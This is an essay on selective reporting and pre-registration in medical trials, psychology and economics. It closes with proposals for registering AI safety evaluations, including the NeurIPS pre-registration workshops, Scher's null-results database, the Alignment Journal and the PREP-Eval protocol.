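A registered primary outcome restrains authors only if somebody compares it with the published article. Before public registries, outsiders needed special access to trial protocols to make that comparison. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), for example, used protocols from the files of Danish ethics committees. Registries let anyone make the comparison, and researchers soon found that many authors were not reporting the outcomes they had registered.

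*Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in leading journals in 2008, three years after the editors' deadline. Only 147 of the trials (46%) had registered a clear primary outcome before they ended, and 89 had not registered at all. In 46 of those 147 trials (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The researchers could assess the effect of the discrepancy in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

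Other researchers found switching about as often. Ewart, Lausen and Millian (2009), in *Undisclosed changes in outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found an undisclosed change to a primary outcome in 31% of 110 trials and to a secondary outcome in 70%. A 2015 review of 27 such comparisons also found a median of 31% for primary outcomes. In the studies that looked at the direction of the changes, about half of the changes favoured significant results, a much lower share than Mathieu's team had found. Registration did not stop switching, even in journals whose editors had demanded registration, but these findings don't show whether switching was more or less common before registration.

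In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford (2019) then tested whether journals would correct the problem when told about it. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each article with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was available, with the registry entry. They accepted a changed outcome if the article disclosed the change. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

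Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies of some size, including missing secondary outcomes. The articles reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly, and 13 trials left out at least one. They reported 55% of the planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new, more than five per trial.

The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials. Their editors published 23 of the letters.

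| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took five months on average to publish a letter. The two journals that rejected every letter belong to the committee that had made registration compulsory ten years earlier. One of them, the *New England Journal*, had the best record on primary outcomes, so its editors may have had less to correct, but 20 of its 22 trials still had at least one undisclosed discrepancy.

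The editors' replies help explain why outcome switching had persisted. *JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries the responsibility of the people who ran the registries. The *New England Journal*'s editors said that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol, which had taken trained researchers up to seven hours. Both journals cited lack of space, which is hard to reconcile with the new outcomes added to the articles they published. The *New England Journal*'s editors also disputed the team's reading of a hepatitis C trial. They pointed to virus levels in the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was the level four weeks after treatment had ended.

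The editors of *Annals* made a more considered defence. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one, and that the discrepancies they had reviewed didn't change what any of the trials meant. The first point doesn't answer the complaint, since Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that a trial's authors disclosed. The second is stronger. Goldacre and colleagues counted discrepancies without testing whether they made the treatments look better, and they failed a trial for omitting one minor outcome just as they did for swapping the main one. Even so, readers who can't see the omitted results have to trust the editors' judgment that the omissions were harmless.

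### Sponsors' own drugs

If companies publish selectively, their drugs should look better in trials they fund than in trials funded by others. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this on 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Companies may also choose to fund trials of better drugs or pick weaker competitors, so she compared trials of the same pair of drugs with different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

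Across the whole sample, a drug's advantage over its comparators was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker had sponsored the trial, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Oostrom found little sign that companies achieved this through their choice of dose, trial length or patients, at least judging by published descriptions. Selective publication was a better explanation. Trials with favourable results were more likely to be published when the drug's maker was the sponsor, but she found no clear link between results and publication for other trials. When she added unpublished trials to the sample, the sponsor's advantage shrank by 20% to 90%, depending on how many more hidden trials she assumed.

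If selective publication explains the advantage, registration should narrow it, and Oostrom found that it did. The advantage was 0.22 standard deviations in articles published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later articles, a statistically significant fall of 0.155. She also found an advantage of 0.19 in trials without a ClinicalTrials.gov number and approximately zero in trials with one.

The second comparison bears more directly on registration but is statistically weaker. Only 12% of the sample had registered, and the difference was significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. The first comparison uses more data but relies on the year of publication. Trials in this field typically took about four years from registration to publication, so many articles from 2006 to 2009 describe trials that began before the editors' rule. Congress also passed its results-reporting law in 2007, and the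 sponsors' advantage kept falling afterwards. Oostrom says that she can't easily separate registration from these other changes.

She also found 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 that met her criteria, but her sample included results for only 23% of them. If registration narrowed the advantage by getting hidden trials published, it did so while the results of most registered trials were still missing. The missing trials may no longer have been mainly the unfavourable ones, but nobody can confirm that without their results.

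### How strong the causal evidence is

None of these researchers could assign registration at random. The editors' rule applied at once to every trial headed for their journals, so it left no comparable group of exempt trials. Comparing registered with unregistered trials from the same years has a different problem, because sponsors who register promptly may be more careful in other ways. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that results from drug trials without advance registration bunched just past the 5% threshold for statistical significance. This pattern would appear if researchers adjusted their analyses until results crossed the threshold, or withheld results that just missed it. But sponsors willing to do that may also be the ones who don't register in advance. Decker and Ottaviani describe the evidence that registration helps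 as limited.

The evidence that reporting improved is stronger than the evidence that registration caused the improvement. Turner's two studies compare the articles with the FDA's files, so a shortage of good new drugs can't explain their result, as it might for the heart trials. Oostrom's work is the best evidence on cause because she holds the drugs constant and finds the change in trials run by a drug's own maker, where selective publication had been greatest. Together, these studies make it likely that registration helped, but none of them shows how much of the improvement it caused.

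These studies also measure only whether treatments appeared to work. Turner's group had earlier found that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious harms incompletely or in ways that conflicted with the FDA's files. The 2022 follow-up did not examine whether companies had become more open about harms, which are the nearest medical equivalent of a failed AI safety test.

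## Registered reports in psychology

Medical trial registration left two gaps. A sponsor could register a trial and never publish it, and the journals that demanded registration rarely compared the finished article with the registered plan. Registered reports are meant to close both gaps by having the journal decide whether to publish a study before the data exist. An editor who has promised to publish a study can't reject it for a disappointing result, and she has the plan on file when the article arrives.

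### From plan to paper

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether hungry people give less to charity. For an ordinary article, she would run the experiment, write it up and send it to a journal. For a registered report, she submits a stage 1 manuscript before running the experiment. It contains an introduction, any preliminary evidence, and the proposed methods and analyses. It might specify 300 participants, half of whom skip lunch, and name the amount donated as the primary outcome.

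Reviewers then assess whether the question is worth asking and whether the experiment could answer it. If they think 300 people are too few, or doubt that missing one meal makes anyone hungry enough, she can still change the design. Reviewers of an ordinary article can point out such mistakes only after the study is done. Once the editor and reviewers are satisfied, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished paper whatever the result, as long as she carries out the study as agreed.

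The researcher collects the data only after the journal accepts her protocol. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, authors can make only minor changes to the protocol after acceptance, and only with the editor's approval. At stage 2 she submits the full paper, which keeps the earlier introduction and methods and adds the results and discussion. Reviewers check that she did what she proposed and that the data support her conclusions. Under *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a template that journals can adapt, editors do not consider how important, novel or clear the results are.

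If the hungry participants gave as much as the others, the journal publishes that result. If they took longer to decide, the researcher may report it as an exploratory finding, but she can't claim she set out to test it. The journal can still reject the paper if she abandoned the agreed method.

### Origins and spread

Psychologists became more interested in such safeguards after 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show psychic ability. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) recounts that critics complained of selective reporting and the lack of a detailed analysis plan, and that some commentators noted many of the same criticisms could apply to mainstream psychology. Chris Chambers joined the editorial board of the journal *Cortex* in 2012 and proposed that it review papers before researchers collected data. *Cortex* adopted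 the format in 2013, and many psychologists signed an open letter urging other journals to do the same.

By June 2021, 295 journals had adopted registered reports, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The center is a non-profit organisation that promotes the format and runs a widely used site for filing study plans. Its *Registered Reports* page now puts the number at over 300, including journals that offered the format only for a single special issue. These counts don't show how many authors choose the format, and the center itself describes adoption as slow in *The Registered Revisions Project*.

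Authors no longer have to start by submitting to a particular journal. Peer Community in Registered Reports (PCI RR) organises the review, and 35 journals have agreed to accept its decisions.

### How often the hypothesis is supported

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared how often psychologists confirm their hypotheses in registered reports and in ordinary articles. They recorded whether each paper's authors concluded that the data supported the first hypothesis they explicitly tested. This was the case in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites another count, by Allen and Mehler, in which 60% of the results in registered reports were null, about five times the rate in ordinary articles.

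Scheel's team counted partial support as support, as van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preregistration in practice*, and this made the 96% somewhat too high. The 152 ordinary articles also did not match the registered reports by topic, because they were a random sample of psychology papers that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis".

Even so, 96% is hard to believe, because a good study will miss some real effects. Suppose that every study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists and a 5% chance of "finding" one that doesn't. If a share *h* of all hypotheses are true, the share that studies support is

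0.8*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*).

If every hypothesis psychologists tested were true and their studies had 80% power, 80% of the results would be positive. The 96% in standard reports therefore requires either that nearly all the hypotheses were true and the studies had unusually high power, or that some null results went unpublished or became positive during the analysis. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the 44% in registered reports requires only that about 52% of the hypotheses were true.

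Researchers may, however, choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, since an author who is unsure of her hypothesis gains more from a promise of publication than one who expects a clear success. Registered reports would then contain more null results even if the format had no effect on how anyone analyses or reports data. This could account for a low share of positive results in registered reports, though it would not explain why the share is so high in ordinary articles.

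The *European Journal of Parapsychology* provides an unusual test of this explanation. From 1976 to 1993 it accepted some papers before researchers had collected data and others afterwards. Wiseman and Watt coded the results without knowing each paper's type, because a research assistant had removed the page that identified it. Only 11 of the 131 hypotheses in the registered reports (8.4%) had statistically significant support, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the other papers. If psychic powers don't exist, all these hypotheses were false, so the registered reports can't have tested riskier ones. Chance alone should produce significant results about 5% of the time, which is within the margin of error for the registered reports but far below the figure for the other papers.

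Neither the type of psychic ability tested nor the date of the paper explained the difference. But the journal did not assign papers to the two groups at random, and Wiseman and colleagues acknowledge that the registered reports may simply have had better designs. The journal also had no stage 2 review and apparently didn't keep the submitted plans, so nobody can check how closely the authors followed them.

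Replications could also lower the share of positive results. An early argument for the format, in *Registered Reports*, was that researchers had little incentive to repeat published studies or report negative findings. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replications succeeded for about 49% of 164 papers with positive results. A set of registered reports containing only replications would therefore probably have a success rate close to the 44% that Scheel's team found.

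But replications alone could explain the gap only if they made up almost all of the registered reports. If half the registered reports were replications with a 49% success rate, and the other half confirmed new hypotheses as often as ordinary articles do, the overall rate would be about 73%. Replications and risky hypotheses together could explain more of the gap. Even the part that replications explain is partly due to selective reporting, which is one reason published findings so often fail to replicate.

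### Judged quality

Promising to publish null results could fill journals with dull or careless work. To test this, Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles. Half the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each reviewer read one paper of each type, in random order. The reviewers scored the question and method before they saw the results, then the analysis and findings, and finally the paper as a whole.

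Registered reports had the higher average score on all 19 criteria. The Center for Open Science describes substantial differences in the rigour of the methods and analysis and in overall quality. The differences in novelty and in whether the findings would inspire new research were so slight that the ordinary articles may have been just as good or slightly better. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the format makes research duller.

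This comparison is weaker evidence that the format makes research better. Comparing papers by the same lead author removes some of the differences between careful and careless researchers, but an author may reserve the format for her most carefully designed study. Errington, the center's research director, acknowledged that without random assignment the conclusion depends on how well the comparison articles match. The reviewers also judged only what the papers contained, so their scores don't show whether authors left results out.

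### Plans that no journal has reviewed

Psychologists can also pre-register a study by filing a dated plan without submitting it to a journal. To isolate the effect of this practice, van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports from their study. They took 193 published studies that had earned a prize or a badge for pre-registration and paired each with an unregistered study on a related topic from the same year. The results were positive for 69% of hypotheses in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the pre-registered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

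The pre-registered studies also had a median sample of 216 people, compared with 116 for the other studies. In 55% of them, researchers had calculated in advance how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

Van den Akker's team had trouble deciding what to count in the unregistered papers. For pre-registered studies, they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. The other studies had no plans, so they counted nearly every statistical result and may have included some that the authors never meant as tests of a hypothesis. Including those results would lower the figure for unregistered studies and could conceal a real benefit of pre-registration. The team also departed from its own registered plan by excluding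 predictions that there would be no effect. It disclosed the change and reported the result both ways, so readers can see that it made no difference.

Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, had combined registered reports with ordinary pre-registered papers.

| Comparison | Registered papers in the sample | Positive results in registered papers | Positive results in unregistered papers |
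|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel, Schijen and Lakens | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Pre-registered only | 69% | 68% |

The gap is widest for registered reports alone and disappears when the sample excludes them. This pattern would be expected if most of the effect came from accepting papers before their results were known. However, the four teams counted results differently, as shown by their figures for unregistered papers, which range from 66% to 96%.

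A more recent comparison did find a difference between pre-registered and other studies. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between the brain and psychological traits. At least one link was significant in 21 of the 26 pre-registered studies (81%) and in 97% of the rest. Three of the 26 were replications, and none of the unregistered studies were. If none of the three replications found a significant link, the figure for the other pre-registered studies would be 21 of 23, or 91%, so these three papers could account for much of the gap.

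### Whether authors follow their plans

Pre-registration restrains authors only if they follow their plans, and few follow them completely. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the 27 studies that earned a pre-registration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the rest, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some but not all, and nine disclosed none. A badge showed that a plan existed, but readers usually had to read the plan themselves to find out whether the authors had kept to it.

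A larger study, *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, by Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, found 385 plans for research using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. EEG researchers make many choices when processing their data, so a plan could restrain them a great deal. Of the 385 plans, 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 (16%) of these papers fully followed their plans, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. The team compared eight features of each study, such as its sample size, rules for excluding data and statistical methods. On average, the papers matched 60% of the details registered in their plans.

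These figures don't show how well pre-registration works without a journal's review, because the sample also included registered reports. They also don't measure how many deviations changed a conclusion. Clayson attributed most deviations to researchers who are short of time and don't think small changes matter, rather than to fraud. His own paper was a registered report that described how his team had departed from its plan.

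The 293 plans without papers may be the greater concern. Some of those studies were presumably still under way, but others may have produced null results that nobody wrote up. Emily Jones of Birkbeck, University of London, suggested that researchers at least post null results alongside the original plan. That would be a voluntary version of the results reporting that American law requires for drug trials.

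### Registration and detailed plans in economics

Economists also register experiments, and their records help show whether registration itself matters or the detail of the plan does. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers calculate statistical significance from a test statistic. A surplus of results just past the significance threshold can indicate p-hacking (trying analyses until one becomes significant). Decker and Ottaviani found such a surplus among unregistered drug trials.

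In economics, registration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking, according to Brodeur and Cook's working paper, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less of it. Such a plan sets out in advance how the researchers will analyse their data. Many registrations had no plan, or one too vague to limit what researchers could do once they had the data. An economist who registers only that she will study the effect of a job-training scheme on "employment" can still choose among hours worked, monthly earnings and whether people have a job at all. A complete plan would commit her to one measure at one date, and to a rule for handling people who drop out.

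Economists who write complete plans may also be more careful in other ways, so the plans may not fully explain the result. It still shows why the number of registrations is a poor measure of how far researchers have limited their choices.

### A retracted paper on replication

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on whether good research practices make findings easier to replicate. Over six years, laboratories at four American universities had discovered 16 new effects and tried to replicate them, using large samples and pre-registration. UC Santa Barbara, one of the four, presented the high success rate as proof that psychologists could produce reliable findings if they worked this way.

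The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. A critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had led to an investigation of more than seven months, according to Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The retraction notice, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes, listed several concerns about the overall replicability study. According to the notice, the researchers had misstated what they designed the study to test. They had not pre-registered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the article stated that they had. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing the data, and had reported data and analyses incompletely.

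These faults show that a claim of pre-registration offers little protection when nobody compares it with the plan, though they don't show that the 16 effects are false. The paper had passed peer review at a prominent journal before two outside critics exposed the problem. If the authors had submitted the study of replicability as a registered report, the editors would have needed its main measure and analysis before accepting it, and the reviewers would have had that plan when they read the results.

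### What prior acceptance adds

Researchers can get some of the benefits of a registered report without a journal's help. The economics results suggest that a sufficiently detailed plan limits p-hacking even when no journal has accepted the study in advance. Stage 1 review makes a plan more likely to contain that detail, and stage 2 reviewers check whether the authors followed it. A funder or an employer could pay people to make the same checks.

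The promise to publish is harder to replace, because a plan alone doesn't stop editors from rejecting a paper for its results, as van den Akker and colleagues point out. The promise should also encourage authors to write up null results, which they often don't do because they expect journals to reject them. It therefore addresses both possible reasons that antidepressant trials went unpublished. Companies may have withheld them or journals may have refused them, and Turner and colleagues could not tell which.

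It is still uncertain how much the promise of publication adds in practice. Schäfer and Schwarz compared registered reports with ordinary pre-registered papers and found similar average effects, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.22. If ordinary pre-registration left many more null results unpublished, the gap should probably have been wider. A randomised trial would give a clearer answer, and Nosek's *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022) sought American government funding for one.

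In-principle acceptance also commits the journal more firmly than the author, who can withdraw the paper after seeing the results. Some journals log withdrawn studies, so readers can at least see that a result is missing. Most psychologists have little reason to withdraw, because they need publications and are already guaranteed one. A company that has tested its own product may prefer no paper to an unfavourable one, so guaranteed publication may not deter it from withdrawing.

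## Registered reports in machine learning and alignment research

Machine learning researchers have also tried reviewing papers before the results exist, but only on a small scale. They publish mainly at annual conferences, and the organisers of two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the most prominent, reviewed study proposals and later published the results.

### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine learning researchers usually compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard public tests. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) argued that this encourages researchers to chase the highest score and leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. After a small trial in computer vision, the same researchers held the first NeurIPS workshop on pre-registration in December 2020 and a second a year later.

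The workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, gives the timetable for 2021. Authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages by 19 September, without results from the experiments that would test their hypothesis. Reviewers had about a week to judge whether the planned experiments could settle the question. Authors then had a week to reply, and the organisers announced their decisions on 22 October. Accepted authors presented their plans at the workshop in December and had until the following spring to submit a full paper with results. Reviewers would then check that they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan. This standard is looser than in psychology, where authors need the editor's approval even for minor changes to the plan.

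Most of the 2020 proposals that can be traced led to finished studies. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), the volume of results, contains 23 papers. Eight proposals had earned a talk at the workshop, and seven of those reappear in the volume. The eighth may have been abandoned, renamed or published elsewhere. The organisers probably gave talks to the stronger proposals, so the completion rate for the rest may have been lower. In 2021 they accepted ten proposals, and at least three led to finished papers, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021), a page in the computer science bibliography dblp.

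Some of the hypotheses failed, as the organisers had hoped. They opened the 2021 workshop by summarising positive and negative results from earlier papers, but the talk's abstract, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), gives no numbers. Anyone could read the 23 papers and count how many supported their hypotheses, as Scheel's team did for psychology. Judging by their titles, most of the papers concern computer vision or general learning methods, and the closest to AI safety are a few on robustness (how well a model copes with altered or unfamiliar inputs).

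dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no edition after 2021. Lack of interest doesn't seem to be the explanation, at least at first, because Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, reported several requests to repeat the 2020 event. The time involved and the modest reward are more likely reasons. In 2021 more than seven months passed between the deadline for proposals and the deadline for results, and the authors gained a paper in a workshop volume, which usually counts for less in a researcher's career than one at the main conference. A team whose idea worked could also take the result to a more prestigious venue, since the accepted proposal did not count as a formal publication. The promise of publication was therefore worth most to researchers who expected their idea to fail, and few people start a project expecting that.

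### Gundersen's case for and against

The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen examined the obstacles more systematically in *The Case Against Registered Reports* (2021) and concluded that he was "not able to build any case against" the format. He checked the submission guidelines of the 20 highest-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share their code and data, but none offered registered reports. The Center for Open Science then listed more than 250 journals that did, none of which specialised in AI. He also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, a general journal, and found no registered reports on AI. Gundersen slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the field showed no trace of the format. The NeurIPS workshop, which his column doesn't mention, had accepted its first proposals a few months earlier.

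That count is five years old. The center's list has grown since then, but its total covers every field and doesn't show whether any of Gundersen's 20 have changed their policy.

Gundersen accepted that the format suits only some AI research. It does not help theorists, or researchers who run experiments to find a hypothesis rather than test one. An extra round of review also takes time, which is a problem for anyone trying to publish a new idea first. Most conferences have one deadline and one round of review each year. A conference with several rounds could accept a plan in one and review the results in another, but its organisers would have to decide what to do when authors missed the last deadline. Gundersen thought registered reports might therefore belong in journals.

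He is less patient with the idea that AI research doesn't need registered reports. Some object that most of the research is theoretical, but 81% of the work he and a colleague surveyed at top AI conferences was experimental. He answers the claim that the field is already rigorous by citing researchers who could not reproduce many recent results on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. He also thinks the field's rapid growth makes its findings less reliable, because many teams work on the same problems and publish their most impressive results. The same mechanism produced the false alarm among 20 honest teams in the earlier example.

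Many safety evaluations would meet Gundersen's criteria for the format. A developer that wants to know whether its model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests has a hypothesis, a measure and a pass mark before it starts. Red-teaming fits less easily because testers change their approach as they learn what gets past the safeguards. Delay is a problem for both. The NeurIPS reviewers and organisers needed almost five weeks to accept a plan, and few developers would postpone a release that long for outsiders to approve their tests. An academic who studies a released model also risks finishing after its developer has replaced it.

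### Pre-registering a predictive model

Researchers can avoid most of that delay by filing a plan without journal review. Jake Hofman and four colleagues adapted this kind of pre-registration to predictive modelling in 2023. One of the five, Jessica, described their method in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a Columbia University blog.

In predictive modelling, researchers train a model on existing data to predict something, such as which teenagers have depression. They normally use one part of the data to train the model, a second to compare versions, and a third, the test data, to measure how well the final version works. If they adjust the model after seeing its test score and then test it again on the same data, the new score will tend to be too high because they have begun to fit the model to the test data.

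Researchers can also get a flattering score without touching the test data, by putting more effort into their own method than into competing methods or by choosing a convenient measure. Jessica gives the example of predicting re-posts on social media. A model that predicts only whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, whereas a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. The first task is easy because few messages reach ten re-posts, so a model can score well by always answering no. In safety testing, likewise, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate if the AI agent misbehaves in 1% of its tasks.

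An ordinary pre-registration would oblige researchers to name their type of model in advance. Hofman's group considered this needlessly restrictive, since people who only want good predictions try many models and keep the best. The group therefore split the plan into two phases:

1. Before training, the researchers record the prediction problem, the variables, how they will build the dataset and transform the data, how they will measure success, and which baselines (simpler or rival methods) they will use for comparison.
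2. After training and comparing models, but before opening the test data, they record the method they have chosen and how they trained it.

Researchers can experiment freely between the protocol's two phases. The group watched six doctoral students use the protocol to predict depression among American school pupils from a 2016 survey. Several needed reminders to be specific about their measures and data transformations. In later interviews, the group asked what else the students might have tried if the test score had been disappointing. Three described steps, such as adjusting the model and returning to the test data, that would probably have made the result unreliable unless they reported them in full. The group had already explained the purpose of pre-registration to them and guided them through the forms. The study had only six students and no comparison group, so it can't establish whether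 the protocol prevents such mistakes, but the students' answers suggest that filling in a form is not enough.

One student objected that researchers could train a model before filing the first part and lie about it. Jessica accepts that the protocol is an honour system and warns against treating it as a mark of good science. Another student realised that he could not have pre-registered his earlier work on behaviour inside language models because it was exploratory, a limit Gundersen also describes.

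A safety team could divide its work in a similar way. It would first fix the behaviour it is looking for, the pass mark and the models it will compare. It would then develop its prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, and record both before running the held-out tasks. This would leave the team far less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. It could still discard the whole study if it disliked the result, because the protocol doesn't commit it to publishing.

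### Scher's database and journal of null results

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher outlined a database of study plans linked to a journal that would accept negative and neutral results. Ideally, the journal would guarantee to publish any study whose plan had been filed, whatever the results, as with a registered report.

Scher saw two practical benefits besides a less biased literature. Researchers could avoid repeating what others had already tried. AI systems that do research might also be able to combine thousands of small studies to predict how new models will behave, and their predictions would be worse if they had access only to the experiments that worked.

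He then listed more objections than benefits. One is that a null result from an incompetent team is almost worthless. Suppose that a new safety technique has a 50% chance of working. A good study has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if there is one and a 5% chance of reporting one if there isn't. If the good study finds nothing, the probability that the technique works falls to

0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

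A bad study might have only a 10% chance of detecting a real benefit. If it finds nothing, the probability that the benefit is real barely falls, from 50% to about 49%. A hundred such entries could mislead a reader who simply counted failures, especially if the teams had all made the same mistake.

Somebody would therefore have to check the quality of the entries, as stage 1 reviewers do for registered reports. But Scher doubts that this would be a good use of qualified people's time, since they could be doing research instead. Writing up a null result also takes time, and few researchers will bother if their colleagues think little of the journal.

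The database would also miss AI companies' private work. Scher mentions this only briefly, but it is the most serious gap for anyone worried about system cards, because a developer would leave the tests it most wants to hide out of a voluntary database.

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a new way to misuse a model. If the database left out a whole line of research for this reason, a novice might notice the gap and work out what was missing. Scher suspects this argument is too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field. He also raises a related problem that seems harder to dismiss. If a team registers a study of whether a model can help novices make a pathogen and then publishes nothing, readers may guess that the answer was yes. Forcing the team to publish could be worse, so the journal would need a way to release the team from its promise to publish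 without revealing why.

The scheme would also need wide support. The medical editors could demand registration because researchers needed their journals. AI safety researchers often publish preprints, technical reports and forum posts without an editor's permission, so a new journal would have little leverage over them. Scher was also unsure how a database would affect the choice of projects. It might draw researchers to projects similar to those already registered, or it might keep them from all trying the same bad idea first.

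He concluded that the scheme "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given the work involved and its chances of success, but he did not estimate either. Most of the work he describes is reviewing and writing up studies. A list of dated plans would take much less, and the Center for Open Science already runs a site where researchers can file them. The list would not solve the quality problem, and many plans would probably never lead to a paper, as happened in EEG research. But readers could at least see how many studies were missing.

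### Voluntary publication

Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as having well-known researchers encourage others to publish negative results and having funders offer small grants for writing them up. Grants would help most where null results go unpublished because nobody has time to write them up, which seems to be common in universities. They would do little to persuade a company to publish a result it prefers to keep private.

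Machine learning researchers have had places to publish failures voluntarily. ICBINB (2021), a NeurIPS workshop for "beautiful" ideas that should have worked, invited unexpected negative results as long as the authors could explain them. An explanation makes a failure more useful to other researchers, but requiring one excludes many null results that readers need. If 20 teams looked for a troubling behaviour in a model that didn't have it, the teams that found nothing would have no surprising failure to explain.

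AI developers also volunteer some unfavourable results, such as those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. These results are useful evidence, but readers can't tell how much else the companies found, because each company chose which bad results to include.

### The Alignment Journal

A group of researchers is launching the Alignment Journal with philanthropic money, though it is not the journal Scher described. The group planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. The journal's editors write that negative results are within its scope and that they "would like more of them". Most of their examples are theoretical, such as proofs that something is impossible, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and failed attempts to formalise an idea where the author can state the reason for the failure. The examples also include refutations of published results.

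Most null results from safety tests would not qualify. The editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or benchmark disappeared. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, but they intend to reject without review any evaluation of a model's abilities or tendencies that lacks a theoretical or conceptual advance. A careful study of whether one model deceives its users would probably be rejected on those grounds, whether or not it found deception.

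The journal's published plans do not include registered reports. Its acceptance criteria also allow editors to reject a study because of its result, since a paper must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This matters less for theoretical work than it would in psychology, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author expected to find. The journal would find it hard to be the only one requiring pre-registration for experiments, since authors could submit elsewhere. The medical editors avoided that problem by adopting their rule together.

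Other parts of the plan would address some of Scher's concerns and some kinds of misleading reporting. The Alignment Journal proposed in an earlier post to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, which would make it easier for them to justify the time. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and caveats. The summary should make spin less effective, because readers would no longer depend on the authors' abstract.

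The journal also intends to list papers publicly once they pass an initial screening. Outsiders could then notice if a listed paper was never published, although they would not know whether the editors had rejected it or the authors had withdrawn it. The list would work like a small registry, but it would include only finished studies that had been submitted and had passed the screening.

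## Proposals for a register of AI evaluations

The Alignment Journal's list will cover only finished studies that their authors chose to submit. To reveal a missing safety test, a registry would have to list the test before anyone knew the result. The most detailed proposal for doing this is PREP-Eval, a 2026 protocol by Carro and colleagues. Most other proposals would make published results easier to read and compare but would not reveal unreported tests.

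### PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval is a step-by-step procedure for planning, running and reporting an AI evaluation. Carro and colleagues wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure, though they also want large developers, outside evaluators and regulators to use it. Two of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. The protocol has six phases:

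1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators state why they are running the evaluation, which system they are testing and what would count as success.
2. **Design.** They choose their methods, justify the choice and specify how they will analyse the data.
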